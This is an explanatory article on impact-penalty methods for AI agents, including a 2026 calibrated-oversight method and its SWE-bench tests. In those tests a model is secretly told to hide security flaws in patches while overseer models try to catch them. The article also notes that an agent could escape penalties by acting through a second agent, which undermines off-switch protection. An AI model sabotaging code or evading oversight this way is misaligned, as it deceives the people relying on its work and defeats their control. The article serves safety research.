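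Attainable utility preservation avoids the pairs but has to learn the value of each auxiliary goal after each action. In SafeLife, the agent did this for 1.1 million steps before the penalty took effect. A shop cannot let an agent experiment on its customers for that long. Turner and colleagues also acknowledge that the penalty affects the agent's final behaviour, so the agent can still make serious mistakes during training. Learned estimates of reversibility or hand-written labels for tools could partly solve these problems, but they would introduce their own errors.

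### Whether an email counts as a change

A penalty can apply only to changes in what the state includes. If the state covers only the shop's own computers, sending the discount email adds one message to the sent folder, and the agent can delete it. Every earlier state can be reached again, so relative reachability assigns the email no lasting penalty, although the customer has read it.

The penalty can apply to the email only if the state includes what the customer knows. The agent then can't return to a state in which she hasn't read it. But the penalty applies equally to a correct receipt and a message that discloses another customer's address, because she can't unread either. To separate the two, the designer has to specify which kinds of knowledge matter, for instance by adding an auxiliary goal that depends on the address staying private.

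Lindner and colleagues make the same point with the example of a chemical plant. An agent controls the plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. One reaction produces a small amount of toxic waste, and another produces a larger amount of harmless waste. The agent chooses the toxic one, and no weight on the penalty corrects this, because the penalty measures the size of the change rather than the harm.

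Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people value, with the weights perhaps learned from human feedback. That would help, but people would again have to say what matters, which is some of the work the method was supposed to avoid.

Naiff and Goel explain why measuring physical change doesn't settle which changes matter. A tiny nudge to the Earth could noticeably shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years, a far larger change in mass and distance than the death of every human being. One proposal they review would track billions of broad features of the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock market. A careful agent should leave most of these roughly as they would have been without it.

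Small actions can also have large effects that nobody could predict, such as a change in the weather weeks later. Lindner and colleagues warn that an agent that compares exact futures will find that almost everything it does has a large effect. The agent then does nothing if the penalty has a high weight, and if the weight is low, the penalty doesn't separate ordinary disturbance from real damage. Better prediction makes this worse, because the agent can trace more consequences. They recommend comparing probabilities instead, which would average out effects unrelated to the agent.

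### When doing nothing is the irreversible choice

Two of the baselines assign no penalty to inaction. Suppose someone has dropped a table in Snowflake by mistake, and an agent with permission to restore it is working on something else on the last day of the retention period. If the agent does nothing, it receives no penalty, and by the next day no user can restore the table. Attainable utility preservation penalises restoring the table because that would make several goals easier to achieve. Relative reachability ignores gains in reachability, so with the stepwise inaction baseline it neither penalises nor rewards restoring the table.

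Measuring change from the starting state would give the agent a reason to rescue the table, if the table existed when the agent began, but it would also give the agent a reason to block new orders. An owner who wants the agent to prevent losses has to include that in the task.

An agent might also get around the penalty through another agent. These measures depend on what the agent itself can do, and Naiff and Goel report that a second agent that the first doesn't control can gain abilities that the penalty doesn't count. A penalty for losing abilities still works in that case, but a penalty for gaining them may not, and that is the part of attainable utility preservation meant to protect the off-switch.

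Lindner and colleagues suggest a more modest use for all these measures. A system could flag an action for human review when the penalty is high, instead of subtracting the penalty from the reward. The measure would then help determine when an approval gate interrupts. A poor estimate would waste someone's time or let an action through unchecked, as a wrong label does now.

### Replacing calculated values with reviewers' scores

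*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, May 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to language-model agents. It replaces the *Q*-values with scores from a group of overseers, each of which can be any program that returns a number, such as a smaller AI model. The method doesn't require calculating what the agent could still achieve or giving the agent extra training.

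At each step, the main agent proposes several actions and gives each a score *U* for how useful it expects the action to be. One of them is a fallback, *a*₀, that the designer assumes is harmless, such as leaving the decision to a person. Each overseer *i* gives every action a score *q*ᵢ. The system then takes the action with the highest value of

*U*(*a*) − λ × Σ |*q*ᵢ(*a*) − *q*ᵢ(*a*₀)|

The formula penalises any difference from the fallback, including a favourable one. If an overseer gives the fallback 0.6 for safety, a patch scoring 0.9 receives the same penalty as one scoring 0.3. The method also penalises irreversible change only if someone instructs the overseers to rate it. An overseer that checks whether code looks suspicious doesn't estimate which future options a change would remove.

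The weight λ adjusts itself. The designer chooses a target rate of harm, α, and a step size, η. After each action, the system learns the harm ℓ, a number from 0 to 1, and updates the weight:

new λ = old λ + η(ℓ − α)

With α at 0.05 and η at 0.3, a fully harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions therefore offset the increase from one fully harmful action, so the rate of harmful actions settles near 1 in 20.

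Overman and Bayati proved that after *n* actions the average harm is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/*n*

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight high enough that the system always chooses the fallback. If λ₀ is 0, λ̄ is 3 and η is 0.3, the second term is 11/*n*, or about 3.7 percentage points after 300 actions and 0.1 after 10,000. The result holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. It requires that the fallback never does harm, that every other action differs from it in at least one overseer's score, and that the system finds out about harm after each action. Weaker versions hold when the reports of harm arrive late or contain errors.

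### What the calibrated method achieved

The main test used 300 real software problems from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. For each one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a quick patch, which served as the fallback, as well as a moderate one and a thorough one. In about half the cases, the researchers secretly told it to hide a security flaw in the thorough patch. Ten overseers running the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 each saw the patches and four random files from the project.

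| Rule for choosing a patch | Patches with a hidden flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the quick patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The system came close to its targets, but at a target of 5% it kept only 2.3 of the 17 percentage points that thorough patches added. Overman and Bayati repeated the test with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models. Against a target of 5%, a single overseer held the rate to 7.1% and ten overseers held it to 4.7%. The weight rises after every failure, so weak overseers can still keep the rate down, though the system may have to choose the fallback more often.

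In another test, the share of tampered patches jumped from 20% to 80% partway through and later fell back. While the share was high, the system let through 6.1%, against a target of 5%. A rival system, in which the overseers voted and the voting threshold adjusted automatically, let through 18.2%.

The researchers also used two text adventure games that come with ratings for unethical choices. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, an agent without oversight made such choices in 21.5% of steps and earned 54.0 points on average. With a target of 15%, the rate was 12.7% and the agent earned 55.5. In *Pendragon Rising*, the same target cut the rate from 30.0% to 12.0%, but the agent's points fell from 435 to 343.

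A gridworld experiment compared the method with the original approach, in which the weight never changes. The agent had to cross a landscape without harming animals, which were common in summer and scarce in winter. In a 70-step winter trial, the agent with an adjustable weight visited 36 squares, while the agent with a fixed weight visited 19. It also harmed more animals that winter (55 compared with 19), but fewer in summer (61 compared with 88). Over longer runs, in which the two agents did harm at nearly equal rates, the agent with an adjustable weight earned 70 points and the other earned 62.

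None of these tests measured whether anyone could undo the harm. A team can replace a flawed patch through version control, at least until an attacker exploits it. The method suits mistakes that can be undone, because it becomes stricter only after something has gone wrong. Overman and Bayati accept that controlling a long-run rate is a poor defence against rare catastrophes, and recommend monitoring individual actions as well. A target of 1% allows about ten harmful actions in every 1,000, which a business can absorb if each costs $50 but perhaps not if each costs $50,000. Starting with a very high weight would prevent the early failures, but the agent would then choose the fallback every time at first.
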